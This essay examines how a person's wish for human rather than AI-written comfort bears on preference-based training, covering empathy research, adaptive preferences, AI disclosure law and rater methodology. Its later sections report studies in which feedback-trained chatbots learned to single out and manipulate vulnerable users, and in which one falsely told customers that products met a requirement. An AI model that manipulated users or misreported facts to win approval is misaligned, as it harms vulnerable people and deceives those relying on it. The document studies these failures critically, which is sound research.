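When people seek comfort, who wrote the message may be part of what they want. If a man likes an unlabelled message because he assumes a friend wrote it, he is rating something he isn't being offered. Telling him the source gives him more information, so his later judgement counts for more under the informed-preference test. But knowing the source may also lead him to judge the message's coherence unfairly, so his blind rating is better evidence of how good the words are, even though his labelled choice better shows whether he wants them from a machine.

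### The debate over machine empathy

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether comfort can be worth having if whoever provides it feels nothing. Inzlicht and colleagues set aside whether AI can really have empathy and ask how its expressions of empathy affect the person who receives them. Their team includes the psychologist Paul Bloom, who has argued against relying on empathy in moral life, and the philosopher Jason D'Cruz. They had disagreed about empathy before, but they agree that AI could make lives better if it helps more people feel heard.

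Inzlicht and colleagues point out that human comfort has serious faults. People get tired, avoid strangers' pain, feel more for members of their own group, and judge those who confide in them. Many people tell a virtual listener things they would keep from a person, and in one experiment people felt as good after confiding in a chatbot as after confiding in a human. Inzlicht and colleagues suggest that people can still take comfort from a listener they know is a simulation, since viewers become attached to television characters they know are fictional.

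Inzlicht and colleagues call undisclosed use of AI "dishonest and manipulative". They also worry that people who get used to a tireless listener may come to resent their friends' more limited sympathy, or that AI may validate someone's wish to exploit a partner. They accept that people may feel most cared for when someone has chosen to make an effort for them. If so, people may benefit less when they know the source is a machine, so the source could matter even if only benefit to the recipient counts.

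That possibility is central to *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023), by the psychologist Anat Perry. Tagesson and Stenseke quote two arguments from it. The first is that once people know an AI produced the words, they can no longer sense that anyone shares their pain or joy. The second, which is close to Morris's explanation for Koko, is that human empathy is valuable because it is demanding and limited, so giving it shows that the other person matters.

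Perry's *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) has since proposed that real empathy leads people to expect more closeness and commitment in future. Empathy that is automated or takes little effort predicts them less well. This explains why a friend's awkward message can matter more than a polished one from a machine. It fits the laboratory results less well, because participants were never going to meet the strangers who wrote to them. They may have been applying a habit that makes sense with friends.

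In *Does it matter if empathic AI has no empathy?* (2024), Garriy Shteynberg, Perry and others compare empathic AI with Nozick's experience machine and argue that contact with someone who really cares has a value that a simulation lacks. The comparison is strongest for users who believe that a chatbot loves them.

Tagesson and Stenseke reply that people's attitudes can't settle what empathy is worth. A parent's empathy is good for a child who doesn't recognise it, and therapy can help someone who distrusts psychologists. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks machine empathy is worthless simply because people reject it. But the parent does care about the child, and the two sides disagree about whether a machine can. By the same reasoning, the fact that people like machine empathy doesn't prove that it gives them everything they wanted from empathy.

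They also question whether empathy has to be scarce. In a study they cite, people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more willing to hug someone from another group. The people they hugged would hardly have felt cheated if they had learned about that belief. Still, a hug takes time that could have gone to someone else, even if the person giving it believes their empathy is unlimited.

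Tagesson and Stenseke expect personalised systems to come closer to human empathy, with each algorithm treating its own user as more important than anyone else. Some users might find that convincing, but others might reply that the company offers every customer the same devotion, so it has nothing to do with them in particular.

Part of the disagreement is about the effects on other people. *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* predicts that people with a constantly available AI will seek less empathy from others and give less. Asking a person for sympathy often imposes on them and often brings unwanted advice, so the AI is an easy choice. If this prediction is right, many individually reasonable choices could leave fewer people willing to listen. That would be a reason for public concern, but it wouldn't make any one user's preference uninformed.

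### When no person is available, or waiting is dangerous

Some people who prefer a human would still rather hear from a machine than get no reply. If the woman who lost her job had a source penalty of 3, she still valued the AI's reply above getting none. If her friend doesn't answer, that reply is the best option left, and sending it with a clear label respects her preference. With a penalty of 30, she would rather have silence, so a system that consoled her anyway would be overriding her, and ordinary sadness gives it little reason to do that.

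A person may also prefer to wait for a human reply. Harsanyi treated willingness to take risks for something as evidence of how much people want it, and giving up two days of quick replies to hear from a human is similar evidence. Such evidence can mislead, because someone in great distress may be unable to wait for something they want very much. A man who wants a machine when only a volunteer is free deserves the same care and should be able to decline the volunteer without explaining himself.

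A preference for human help deserves less weight when the person is in danger. Suppose someone has taken an overdose, says they will only talk to a human, and would have to wait twenty minutes for one. A chatbot should tell them at once to call an ambulance and help them do so. Harsanyi's test supports this, since panic and despair are among the states of mind he thought could hide a person's true preferences.

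The political theorist Robert Goodin, in *Laundering preferences* (1986), takes a calmer case from Gerald Dworkin. A driver refuses to wear a seat belt although he understands the risk. His plans and commitments all require him to stay alive and healthy, so we can appeal to them against his dislike of the belt. The person who took the overdose probably has such plans too, even if they can't think about them now.

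This reasoning is easy to abuse, because anyone can claim that a wiser version of you would agree with them. In an emergency, it justifies letting a machine give a few urgent instructions until a person arrives. It doesn't justify passing the machine off as human, or keeping the conversation going for an hour after a human is free. It can also justify overriding someone's insistence on talking only to a machine, since that person may need a paramedic.

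### Preferences that resemble prejudice

Some preferences deserve no weight, even though people would keep them however much they learned. Harsanyi excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought our duties to satisfy other people's wants come from goodwill towards everyone, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help them hurt another out of spite.

Goodin wanted to remove such preferences before adding up what people want, instead of relying on rights to block the worst results afterwards. He argued that counting a wish to humiliate someone itself disrespects that person, even if the wish does not prevail.

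In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin separated *personal preferences*, about what a person gets for themselves, from *external preferences*, about what other people get. In his example, a white applicant to a segregated law school may like segregation because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Dworkin argued that counting external preferences makes people's prospects depend on how much others respect them or their way of life.

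"I want a person to comfort me" is a personal preference in this sense. "Nobody should take comfort from a machine" is external, and so is "people should stop being sentimental and use the chatbot". On Dworkin's view, neither external preference should affect what a system does for somebody else. The rule also excludes kind wishes, such as a mother's hope that her adult son will have friends to console him. That seems right when a system is answering the son, who can speak for himself.

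Dworkin's distinction doesn't settle every case. A patient who refuses a nurse because of her race is expressing a preference about who provides his own care, which is by definition a source preference. It is objectionable because of the contempt behind it and the humiliation it causes the nurse. A patient can ask for a woman doctor, or for a counsellor who has also lost a child, without despising anyone.

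Most reasons for preferring a person to a machine have nothing to do with contempt. Someone who wants to hear from their sister, for example, isn't prejudiced against everyone else. Even a contemptuous refusal humiliates no one if the AI has no feelings, though it would be harder to defend if the AI had them. Someone who prefers a machine deserves the same benefit of the doubt, since they may simply want privacy. Their preference would become objectionable if they enjoyed refusing to speak to people of a certain kind.

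### Preferences that fade through resignation

A person can lose a preference without learning anything. In the fable behind Elster's *Sour Grapes*, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster called the result an *adaptive preference*, one that shifts, without the person intending it, to fit what they can get. If we counted only the fox's present wishes, we would find no harm in keeping the grapes from him.

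An isolated man may go through something similar. He wants company at first, finds none, and after a year with a chatbot says he never much liked people. He may have discovered that he prefers machines, or he may have stopped wanting company because it was too painful to want what he couldn't have. His approval of the chatbot would look the same in both cases.

Elster suggests some ways to tell learning from resignation. A preference that comes from experience usually lasts when the old options return, whereas a resigned one tends to reverse. If the man joins a walking group and soon wants to talk to its members about his worries, his earlier preference was probably resigned. Resigned people also tend to belittle what they can't have, and often go too far. Someone who deliberately adjusts his wishes is more likely to find good points in what he has. "The chatbot is a comfort in the evenings"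 is therefore less likely to reflect resignation than "people are all false anyway".

Elster also proposed, tentatively, that a change in someone's options shouldn't reverse how they rank two things. A fox who gives up on grapes has no reason to switch from preferring raspberries to preferring strawberries. By this standard, a man who preferred friends to chatbots could become indifferent after his friends move away, but coming to prefer chatbots would be a warning sign. It would be only a warning, because he may have first tried a chatbot after they left and found it better than he expected.

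A preference for people can be adaptive too. Someone without a decent internet connection may scorn chatbots because they can't easily use them. Elster also describes the opposite, where people want something because they can't have it. If comfort from machines becomes easy to get and human attention becomes scarce, some people may start to want human attention because it is scarce, and lose interest once they have it.

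The best evidence that a preference isn't resignation is that the person could easily have chosen otherwise. A man who turns down regular visits from a friendly neighbour because he likes his chatbot gives better evidence of his preference than a man whom nobody visits. Until the second man has had the choice, his contentment is weak evidence that he wouldn't want a visitor.

### Preferences that an AI system has shaped

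Elster distinguished the fox's change of heart from manipulation, where someone else produces the new desires. He doubted that rulers could make their subjects content on purpose, and thought they did so mostly as a by-product of how they behaved. Approval-based training can also change users' preferences without anyone intending it. If a chatbot's users gradually stop minding that it is a machine, and then give it better ratings, training can reinforce whatever caused the change.

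In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues argue that training methods that treat preferences as fixed can reward a system for changing those preferences in ways people may not want. They compared eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when preferences change, including serving the preferences a person starts with and serving the ones they end up with. Each either allowed undesirable influence or made the system too cautious.

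Neither a person's first preferences about the source nor his last ones are enough on their own. If only the first counted, the man who remembered clumsy old chatbots would be held to his old view even after learning that they had improved. But counting only the last would let a chatbot earn approval by persuading him that his friends didn't understand him. How his preferences changed seems to matter more than when. He might be content to learn that he had changed his mind after many honest and helpful conversations, but not after the chatbot had discouraged him from calling anyone else.

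Later work suggests that such influence may be hard to notice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with the rest. If something similar happened with lonely users, a survey of the average user could miss it.

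Rejecting every preference shaped by outside influences would be too strict. Kniess (2021), in *Libertarian Paternalism and the Problem of Preference Architecture*, points out that the social environment influences which preferences people adopt as well as which choices they make. A wish for comfort from a human may also have been shaped by outside influences, such as a loving family or years of watching films that portray robots as dangerous.

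In an experiment that Tagesson and Stenseke describe, researchers led some participants to believe that an AI had caring motives, others that it was manipulative, and others that it had no particular motive. Those who believed it had caring motives found it more empathetic, and the effect was stronger with a more sophisticated system. Tagesson and Stenseke take this as a sign that people may come to accept machine empathy as genuine. But a preference for either the machine or people would fail Harsanyi's test if it depended on a made-up story about the AI's motives.

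## What about people who receive messages that someone else wrote with AI?

In most of the cases so far, the person judging the AI's words was also the person they were written for. When someone uses a chatbot to write to somebody else, these are different people. Suppose Ruth's husband has died, and her colleague Daniel asks a chatbot for a condolence note to send her. Daniel is the sender and Ruth is the *recipient*, the person who gets a message that someone else wrote with AI.

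The chatbot offers two drafts. Daniel picks the warmer one, changes a few words, clicks the thumbs-up and sends the note under his own name. Ruth finds it moving and thanks him for taking the time. The developer can learn from Daniel's choice and his thumbs-up, but it gets no feedback from Ruth, the person who might mind that he didn't write the note.

Ruth may want Daniel's own words rather than human words in general. If so, a note that Daniel's secretary wrote for him would disappoint her too. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, cite earlier research that fits this. In that research, people saw a writer as less of an author the more an AI had helped, and help from another person had a similar effect.

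### Why better feedback from senders is not enough

When a chatbot writes to its own user, a developer can uncover a source penalty by asking users to compare the chatbot's reply with a person's, with both correctly labelled. This comparison doesn't work when the user sends the chatbot's writing to someone else. If Daniel compares the chatbot's note with one he wrote himself, the developer learns how much Daniel minds using a machine, but not whether Ruth minds receiving a note written by one.

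Some of Ruth's preference could still reach the data through Daniel, because he wants to comfort her and may think about how she would react. Suppose she would value the note 3 points less if she knew that a chatbot wrote it. Daniel guesses this correctly, but thinks there is only a 10% chance that she will find out. If he cares only about how she will feel, he takes off 0.3 points, so he will still prefer the chatbot's note if he thinks it is more than 0.3 points better than his own.

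If only experience counts, 0.3 may be the right amount. On a desire theory, the full 3 points count, because the note fails to give Ruth what she wanted whether or not she finds out. Daniel might agree and write the note himself. But then the developer is relying on senders to know what their recipients want and to give it weight even when nobody would notice if they didn't.

Ruth's thanks don't help either, because if Daniel told the chatbot that she loved the note, the developer would get approval from someone who thought Daniel had written it. Koko at least asked recipients to rate the replies and told them that a bot was involved.

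### What the label says about the sender

Ruth also learns something about Daniel from his condolence note. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) tested how an AI label changes what readers infer about the sender. Participants imagined organising a neighbourhood event with a friend called John, then read a short message from him. ChatGPT had written all the messages, but only some carried the label "parts of this message were written with the help of AI".

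In the first experiment, 119 people read either an apology from John or a message blaming them for the event's failure. They rated how likely a warm person would be to write that way, and how likely a cold person would be. The researchers divided the first rating by the sum of the two, so a score of 0.5 means the message doesn't indicate whether its writer is warm or cold. The apology scored 0.75 and the blame 0.39 without the label, but both scored 0.50 with it.

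The second experiment added a message of thanks and a boast, and asked 280 people to rate John's warmth on a seven-point scale.

| John's message | No label | AI label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 | −0.83 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 | −1.08 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 | +0.23, not significant |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 | +0.14, not significant |

Khadpe and colleagues conclude that the label weakens whatever a message reveals about its sender, good or bad. The evidence is much stronger for the good. John clearly got less credit for thanking and apologising when the label was present, but the label did not significantly reduce blame in either experiment. With about 35 people or fewer per group, the experiments could easily have missed a modest effect.

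The label didn't make John seem cold. Even with it, he seemed warmer when he expressed thanks than when he boasted. About half of the reasons people gave for his using AI were that he needed help finding the words, and only 9 out of 145 were that he didn't care about the other person. People did rate him as less competent with the label (4.09) than without it (4.70).

John and his event were imaginary, and people who have known a friend for years have better evidence of his warmth than one text message. The label may matter more between colleagues like Ruth and Daniel. If Ruth is wondering whether she could ring Daniel on a bad evening, a note he struggled over is a better sign than one he approved in twenty seconds. Khadpe and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people who sent condolences seemed less warm when the message appeared AI-assisted.

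### When the sender is a doctor

Hospitals have begun using AI to draft doctors' replies to patients, partly because answering messages contributes to burnout. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina. Participants imagined writing to a doctor about a prescription refill, a side effect or a possible cancer on a scan. They then read a reply written by either a physician or GPT-3.5. The reply came with either no notice or a notice, sometimes false, that named a human or an AI as the author.

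People rated the AI's replies higher, by 0.30 points for satisfaction and 0.43 for feeling cared for on five-point scales. A notice naming an AI lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with one naming a human. The effects of author and notice did not significantly interact, so an honestly labelled AI reply should still score about 0.17 points higher for satisfaction than an honestly labelled human one. Most people were satisfied in every case, with 78% saying so when the notice named an AI and 82% when it named a human. The notice's effect did not vary significantly with the seriousness of the question.

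Replies with no notice did about as well as those with a notice saying a person wrote them. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that patients assume a person wrote to them unless told otherwise. If so, a doctor who sends an AI's draft without saying so gets the same credit as one who falsely claims to have written it.

The wording of the notice also affects whether it is honest. In a follow-up survey of 893 participants, the most popular of five wordings was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools", which 33% ranked first. This notice would have misdescribed the replies the patients had just read, because the physicians in this study had made only minimal changes to the AI's text. It would be fair if Dr. T. had done most of the writing.

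Naming a doctor alongside an AI doesn't always undo the effect of the AI label. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports that a label naming both lowered perceived empathy as much as one naming an AI alone. ChatGPT had drafted all the advice and a physician had edited and checked it, so the joint label was the accurate one. In the second of the two experiments, with 1,230 British adults, both labels also made people less willing to follow the advice (d of at least 0.31).

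Those participants were judging advice given to other people, and their actions didn't match their ratings. At the end, the researchers offered them a link to the service that had supposedly given the advice. About 23% saved the link after seeing the joint label, compared with 19% for each of the other labels, and the differences were not significant.

Cavalier and colleagues argue that patients should know when a message was written with AI, even if knowing makes them slightly less satisfied, because the source of medical information is relevant to their care and doctors already have more power than patients do. They also consider letting each patient choose whether to be told, which they think is ethically reasonable but hard to put into practice.

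### Why senders keep quiet

A hospital can absorb a loss of 0.13 points, but individuals may have more to lose. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people and organisations that disclosed using AI in their work consistently lost trust. The University of Arizona's *Eller Research Shows Disclosing AI Use Can Backfire* reports that more than 5,000 people took part, and that trust fell by 16% for a professor who used AI for grading, 18% for firms that used it in advertisements and 20% for graphic designers.

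Gentler wording didn't prevent the loss of trust, even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading. Trust fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. It fell less among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate. Schilke and Reimann attribute the drop to legitimacy, meaning that people see using AI as a less proper way to do the job.

Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use than when the sender admitted it, so senders who think they might get caught have a reason to admit it. Suppose that admitting it reduces trust by 1 unit and exposure reduces it by 2. A sender who cares only about trust should then keep quiet unless the chance of exposure is above 50%. The chance is probably much lower for a private note that one grieving person reads once or twice. The experiments mostly concerned work, so how much trust a sender would actually lose over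 a condolence note is unknown.

Sahebi and colleagues found the same conflict in recipients' attitudes. They showed 547 people an email or a social media post about remote work, and said that its sender had written it alone, with AI's help, or had left it entirely to an AI. People found the message less trustworthy and less authentic when AI was involved, and were less willing to rely on it. Yet they thought it important for senders to disclose AI use. Sahebi and colleagues call this a "disclosure paradox" and warn that it encourages senders to hide their use of AI.

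The two attitudes are consistent, though. People want to be told who wrote a message because knowing changes how they react to it.

Training on senders' approval is likely to make this worse. Suppose one of Daniel's drafts includes the line "I had some help finding the words". Ruth might appreciate it, but Daniel will probably choose the other draft, because the line makes him look less caring. If most senders do the same, the model learns to leave such lines out, even though nobody at the company wanted to deceive recipients. Collecting more feedback from senders would make the model omit them more consistently.

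Hidden AI help also hurts people who write their own messages. Recipients who suspect AI find a message less empathic, and someone who wrote every word himself can't easily prove it.

### The case for letting senders decide

People have long borrowed words for personal messages. They buy cards with printed verses, copy out prayers, and ask a sister to look over a difficult letter, and nobody expects them to name who helped. On this view, a message is the sender's own if he chose it and means it. So if Daniel reads the chatbot's draft, finds that it expresses what he feels, and signs it, the sympathy is his even though the chatbot wrote the words.

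Ruth's wish is about her own life, but satisfying it would take Daniel's time and effort, and he doesn't owe her a letter. A duty to disclose that he used AI might force him to reveal things about himself, such as dyslexia or poor English. It could also lead him to send nothing, which would be worse for Ruth if she would rather have a note written with AI than none.

These are good reasons not to treat every use of AI as deception. But the comparison with a printed card works partly because everyone can see that the card is printed. Ruth would credit Daniel for choosing and posting it, and perhaps for the line he added by hand, but not for the verse. Audiences likewise know that presidents have speechwriters. A chatbot's note under Daniel's name, however, looks just like one he wrote.

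Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac* is a closer parallel. Roxane falls in love with the handsome Christian largely through letters that his eloquent friend Cyrano wrote for him. Christian really does love her, but it would be odd to say that who wrote the letters concerned only him, because she was choosing a husband partly based on them.

The sender's freedom to decide alone should therefore depend on what the message leads the recipient to believe. If Daniel uses AI to fix his grammar, he probably doesn't mislead Ruth about anything she cares about. But if a chatbot writes "I've been trying to find the right words all week", Daniel's approval doesn't make the sentence true. Being free to get help also doesn't entitle him to lie if Ruth asks whether he wrote the note himself. If she has told her friends that she wants to hear from them only in their own words, he can write two plain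 sentences himself or send nothing.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the main disclosure laws in the European Union and California protect people who talk to an AI system far more than people who receive messages written with one. The EU's rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these rules, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

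Companies that provide chatbots must design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. This duty covers only direct interaction. According to the guidelines, it doesn't apply when the person conducting the exchange properly reviews the AI's text before sending it, so it doesn't cover Daniel's note. It also wouldn't cover a reply like Koko's if a volunteer had properly checked the draft. A company can't avoid the duty just by giving staff the chance to check.

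An AI agent that handles someone's correspondence by itself does fall under the rule. Its provider must design it to disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. The software that answered from the sister's account, without her seeing the news, should have identified itself.

Article 50 also requires providers to put a machine-readable mark in the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate, and to provide a way to detect the mark. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that an amending law gave systems already on the market before August 2 until December 2, 2026 to comply, so the duty now covers both old and new systems. It exempts grammar correction and translation, but not a rewrite that changes the style, structure and meaning of a text.

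A chatbot's condolence note should therefore carry a mark when the chatbot produces it, but the mark need not be visible to Ruth. To find an invisible mark, she would have to become suspicious and run the note through a detection tool, and Daniel's changes might have removed it.

Visible labels are required only for some content. People who use AI professionally must label *deepfakes* (realistic but false images, audio or video). They must also label texts that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless an editor has reviewed the text and taken responsibility for it. The European Commission doesn't count private correspondence as published, even when it is professional, so Article 50 doesn't require a doctor to label an AI draft that they check and send to a patient. Other laws or professional rules may still require a label.

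People who use AI for purely personal purposes don't have to label what they make with it. The guidelines give the example of a family Christmas card with deepfake pictures. The company whose system made the pictures must mark them in machine-readable form, but the person who sends the card doesn't have to tell anyone that they are deepfakes.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, is narrower. It covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service or productivity, among others. If a reasonable person using a companion chatbot would mistake it for a human, the company must clearly say that it isn't one. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

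That notice goes to the person in the conversation. If Daniel asked a companion chatbot for the note, he would be entitled to the notice that the chatbot wasn't human, though he already knew that. Ruth never interacted with the chatbot, so the company owes her nothing under this law.

A further law, which the governor approved in September 2026, keeps the notice and replaces the rules for minors. *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires companies, from July 1, 2027, to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from telling children that the chatbots are human or capable of emotion. This law also protects the chatbot's users but not the people they write to.

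Lawmakers have good reason not to require labels on private notes written with AI, since enforcing the rule would mean inspecting people's letters. But without such a rule, Ruth depends on Daniel to be honest about using a chatbot, and on whether the chatbot makes that any easier.

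## How could training take the source into account?

The law lets Daniel decide whether to tell Ruth about the chatbot, but the chatbot's developer could still train it differently. The developer could collect comparisons that include human replies, ask people for feedback later, let users say where they want comfort to come from, or write rules for the system to follow.

### Comparing a machine's reply with a person's

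If raters mark a reply down because an AI wrote it, the penalty cancels out when they compare two AI replies, but it shows up when they know that a person wrote one of them. Suppose raters compare the AI's reply to the woman who lost her job with her friend's reply, and 88% prefer the AI's when neither is labeled. When similar raters see the same two replies with correct labels, only 27% do.

To turn these percentages into a penalty, the developer takes the *log-odds* of each, which is the natural logarithm of the share who chose the AI's reply divided by the share who chose the friend's. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the log-odds equal the difference in utility between the two replies:

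- without labels, ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2
- with labels, ln(0.27 / 0.73) ≈ −1

Raters put the AI's reply 2 points ahead when they judge only the words and 1 point behind when they also know the source, so the penalty is 3 points.

This calculation assumes that raters without labels don't guess who wrote what. If they do guess, they deduct part of the penalty from each reply's rating, in proportion to how strongly they suspect a machine wrote it. The table shows what a developer would infer when the true penalty is 3.

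| Suspicion that a machine wrote the AI's reply | Suspicion that a machine wrote the friend's reply | Prefer the AI's, blind | Prefer the AI's, labelled | Inferred penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 27% | 3.0 |
| 20% | 80% | 98% | 27% | 4.8 |
| 80% | 20% | 55% | 27% | 1.2 |

Blind raters' suspicions that a machine wrote a reply can make the estimate far too high or too low, unless they suspect both replies equally. A developer could correct for this by asking the raters, after they choose, how likely it is that a machine wrote each reply. If they answer m_A for the AI's reply and m_F for the friend's, the measured drop in log-odds is p × (1 − m_A + m_F), and the developer can solve for p.

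Swapping the labels for another group of raters avoids the problem, because the penalty can be calculated without blind raters as half the difference in log-odds between correct and swapped labels. In Haverals and Martin's experiment on literary style, the log-odds for blind readers were 0.21, close to the midpoint of 0.19 between the correct and swapped conditions, as one would expect if blind readers suspected both passages about equally. But this method requires lying to raters, and it works only if they believe the swapped labels.

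The calculation also assumes that the label changes only who the rater thinks wrote the reply. Haverals and Martin named Queneau as the human author in their labels, so part of the penalty they measured in people could come from admiration for a famous writer. Similarly, a rater who sees a comforting reply labeled "from a friend" may expect the friend to understand the situation better, and the developer would mistake that expectation for a source preference.

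An average penalty may also be far from any individual rater's penalty. Suppose half the raters have no penalty and the other half have a penalty of 6. With labels, 88% of the first half and 2% of the second choose the AI's reply, or 45% overall. The developer would infer a penalty of 2.2, although the true average is 3 and no rater's penalty is near either number. The developer needs several comparisons from each person to discover the split.

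The raters' time would be fairly cheap. When two replies are about equally popular, about 800 independent comparisons with labels and 800 without would be enough to estimate the average penalty to within about 0.2 either way. The human replies would cost more because somebody has to write them, and although a developer can hire writers, it can't hire a rater's own relatives. Psychologists have already made such comparisons using compassionate replies from strangers, but they were studying people's attitudes, not training a chatbot.

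Subtracting 3 from the score of every comforting reply leaves their order unchanged. Knowing the penalty therefore changes what a system learns only if raters also compare these replies with ones that help the woman reach her friend.

### How the question changes the answer

Raters looking at a labelled pair may judge the writing or imagine needing the comfort, depending partly on what the developer asks them.

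In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested how much instructions affect people's choices. Participants learned a simple game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 points for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short routes. One route might earn more points straight away, while the other was the better decision for the whole game. Everyone had learned the same scoring, so the researchers could see how the question itself affected the choice.

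Participants who were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" followed immediate points more closely than those asked the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?" (p < 0.05). A third group was asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?", and their choices moved in the intended direction, but not significantly. Each group had only nine people. In a version of the game that involved chance, one question significantly shifted choices towards a standard the researchers had not intended.

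Teaching people how to judge the routes had a stronger effect. Ten participants learned to count immediate points and ten learned to assess decisions, and both groups followed their lesson closely (p < 0.01). When the researchers repeated the experiment with new participants but changed the game after the lesson, only the lesson about points carried over. The researchers suspect the other method, which takes more calculation, had tired people out.

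If wording matters this much for comfort too, the wording of the question put to raters could decide whether a source preference gets into the data. Asking "Which reply is better?" prompts raters to judge the writing, while asking "Which would you rather have received, knowing who wrote it?" prompts them to consider the source as well. A developer could just as easily keep the preference out by training raters to ignore who wrote each reply.

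The researchers could check people's answers against the game's correct score, but there is no such score for how much a grieving man wants to hear from his brother. If a developer trained raters to care about the source, the developer couldn't tell whether the raters already had that preference or got it from the training. Changing the question therefore seems safer than teaching people how to answer it.

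Raters may also answer according to what they want for other people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement because they believed their answers would shape an AI system. Someone who enjoys a machine's sympathy might still rate it lower because she thinks machines shouldn't console anyone. That is an external preference in Ronald Dworkin's sense, and a developer who wants to know how users would like to be comforted should ask about such preferences separately.

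### Letting an AI do the judging

To save money, a developer might ask another AI model to make the labelled comparisons. The AI judges in Haverals and Martin's experiment had a source penalty about two and a half times as large as people's. All 13 models reacted more strongly to the labels than people did on average. The models reacted in much the same way when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and even when they credited the machine's passage to "an award-winning AI", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain the strong reaction.

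A second experiment tested whether the effect was specific to GPT-4's writing. Fourteen models wrote passages in 30 styles, and each model compared all 14 models' passages with Queneau's. The models chose the AI's passage 39.9% of the time when the labels were correct and 65.7% when they were swapped, which implies a penalty of about 0.53. This is smaller than the penalty in the first experiment but nearly twice the 0.28 found in people.

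Scaling down the AI judges' exaggerated penalty would not fully correct their judgements, because the labels also affected how they applied rules that have nothing to do with the author. One style was a lipogram, a text that avoids a particular letter, here "e". GPT-4's attempt contained nine "e"s, while the human version had none. AI judges chose GPT-4's version 29% of the time with correct labels and 64% when it was labelled as human-written. One judge praised it for leaving out the letter throughout. People moved the other way, from 39% to 18%, although each of these figures rests on fewer than 40 judgements.

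In the second experiment, the models also explained their choices. Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations in which the same model discussed the same two passages under correct and swapped labels. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of pairs. When a model moved an argument about vocabulary, rules or genre from one passage to the other, it moved it to the passage with the human label at least 85% of the time. A developer who needs to separate the quality of a text from its source can't rely on judges whose assessments of quality change with the label.

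These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently. The problem arises only when the judge sees a label. An AI judge that compares two unlabelled replies from the same chatbot can't react to their source, but it also can't measure a source penalty.

### Asking again later

People sometimes approve of a reply because they don't yet know what will come of it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested training on what they call *hindsight* feedback, which people give after they see the outcome.

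The researchers built chatbots that recommended products, restaurants or courses. Another AI model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, made a choice and compared pairs of conversations. For one version of the chatbot, Llama gave feedback right after choosing. For the other, it first learned the simulated outcome of its choice, such as whether a product met the customer's requirements. The researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training for each kind of recommendation.

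They then tested the two shopping chatbots on 200 people. Participants had a requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution, but had to ask the chatbot which products met it. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return what they had bought.

| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
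|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

Buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product scored 1. The first ratings barely differed between the chatbots, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to avoid the one that served people worse. In one example, a model trained on immediate feedback claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

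The simulation helped because it didn't depend on what the chatbot had told the customer. A chatbot can get better immediate feedback by making a customer too optimistic, but its claims don't change how sharp the screen is in the simulation. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to mislead, since the chatbot's words don't affect the simulation's errors.

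This method doesn't yet work for source preferences. The simulation can look up whether a screen has 8K resolution, but the developer doesn't yet know how a woman will feel when she learns that software answered her, or how lonely she will be next month. A simulated woman's reaction would come from the AI model's predictions, which might exaggerate people's dislike of machines, as the AI judges did. Hindsight also doesn't solve the cancellation problem if both replies come from a machine.

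The developer can reveal the source without a simulation by telling raters who wrote each reply. To measure lasting effects, it could ask real users again after a few weeks. A fair test would randomly give some users a comforting reply and others a reply that also helped them contact a friend, then ask both groups how they were and what they wished had happened. The later answers would show whether helping users contact a friend benefited those who wanted human company and annoyed those who didn't.

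Asking users for feedback later would be slow, and many wouldn't answer, as happened in the year-long survey of Character.AI users. Someone who has had 200 conversations in a month also can't say which reply made a difference. Later feedback is therefore better suited to choosing between broad policies, such as how often to suggest calling a friend, than to scoring single messages.

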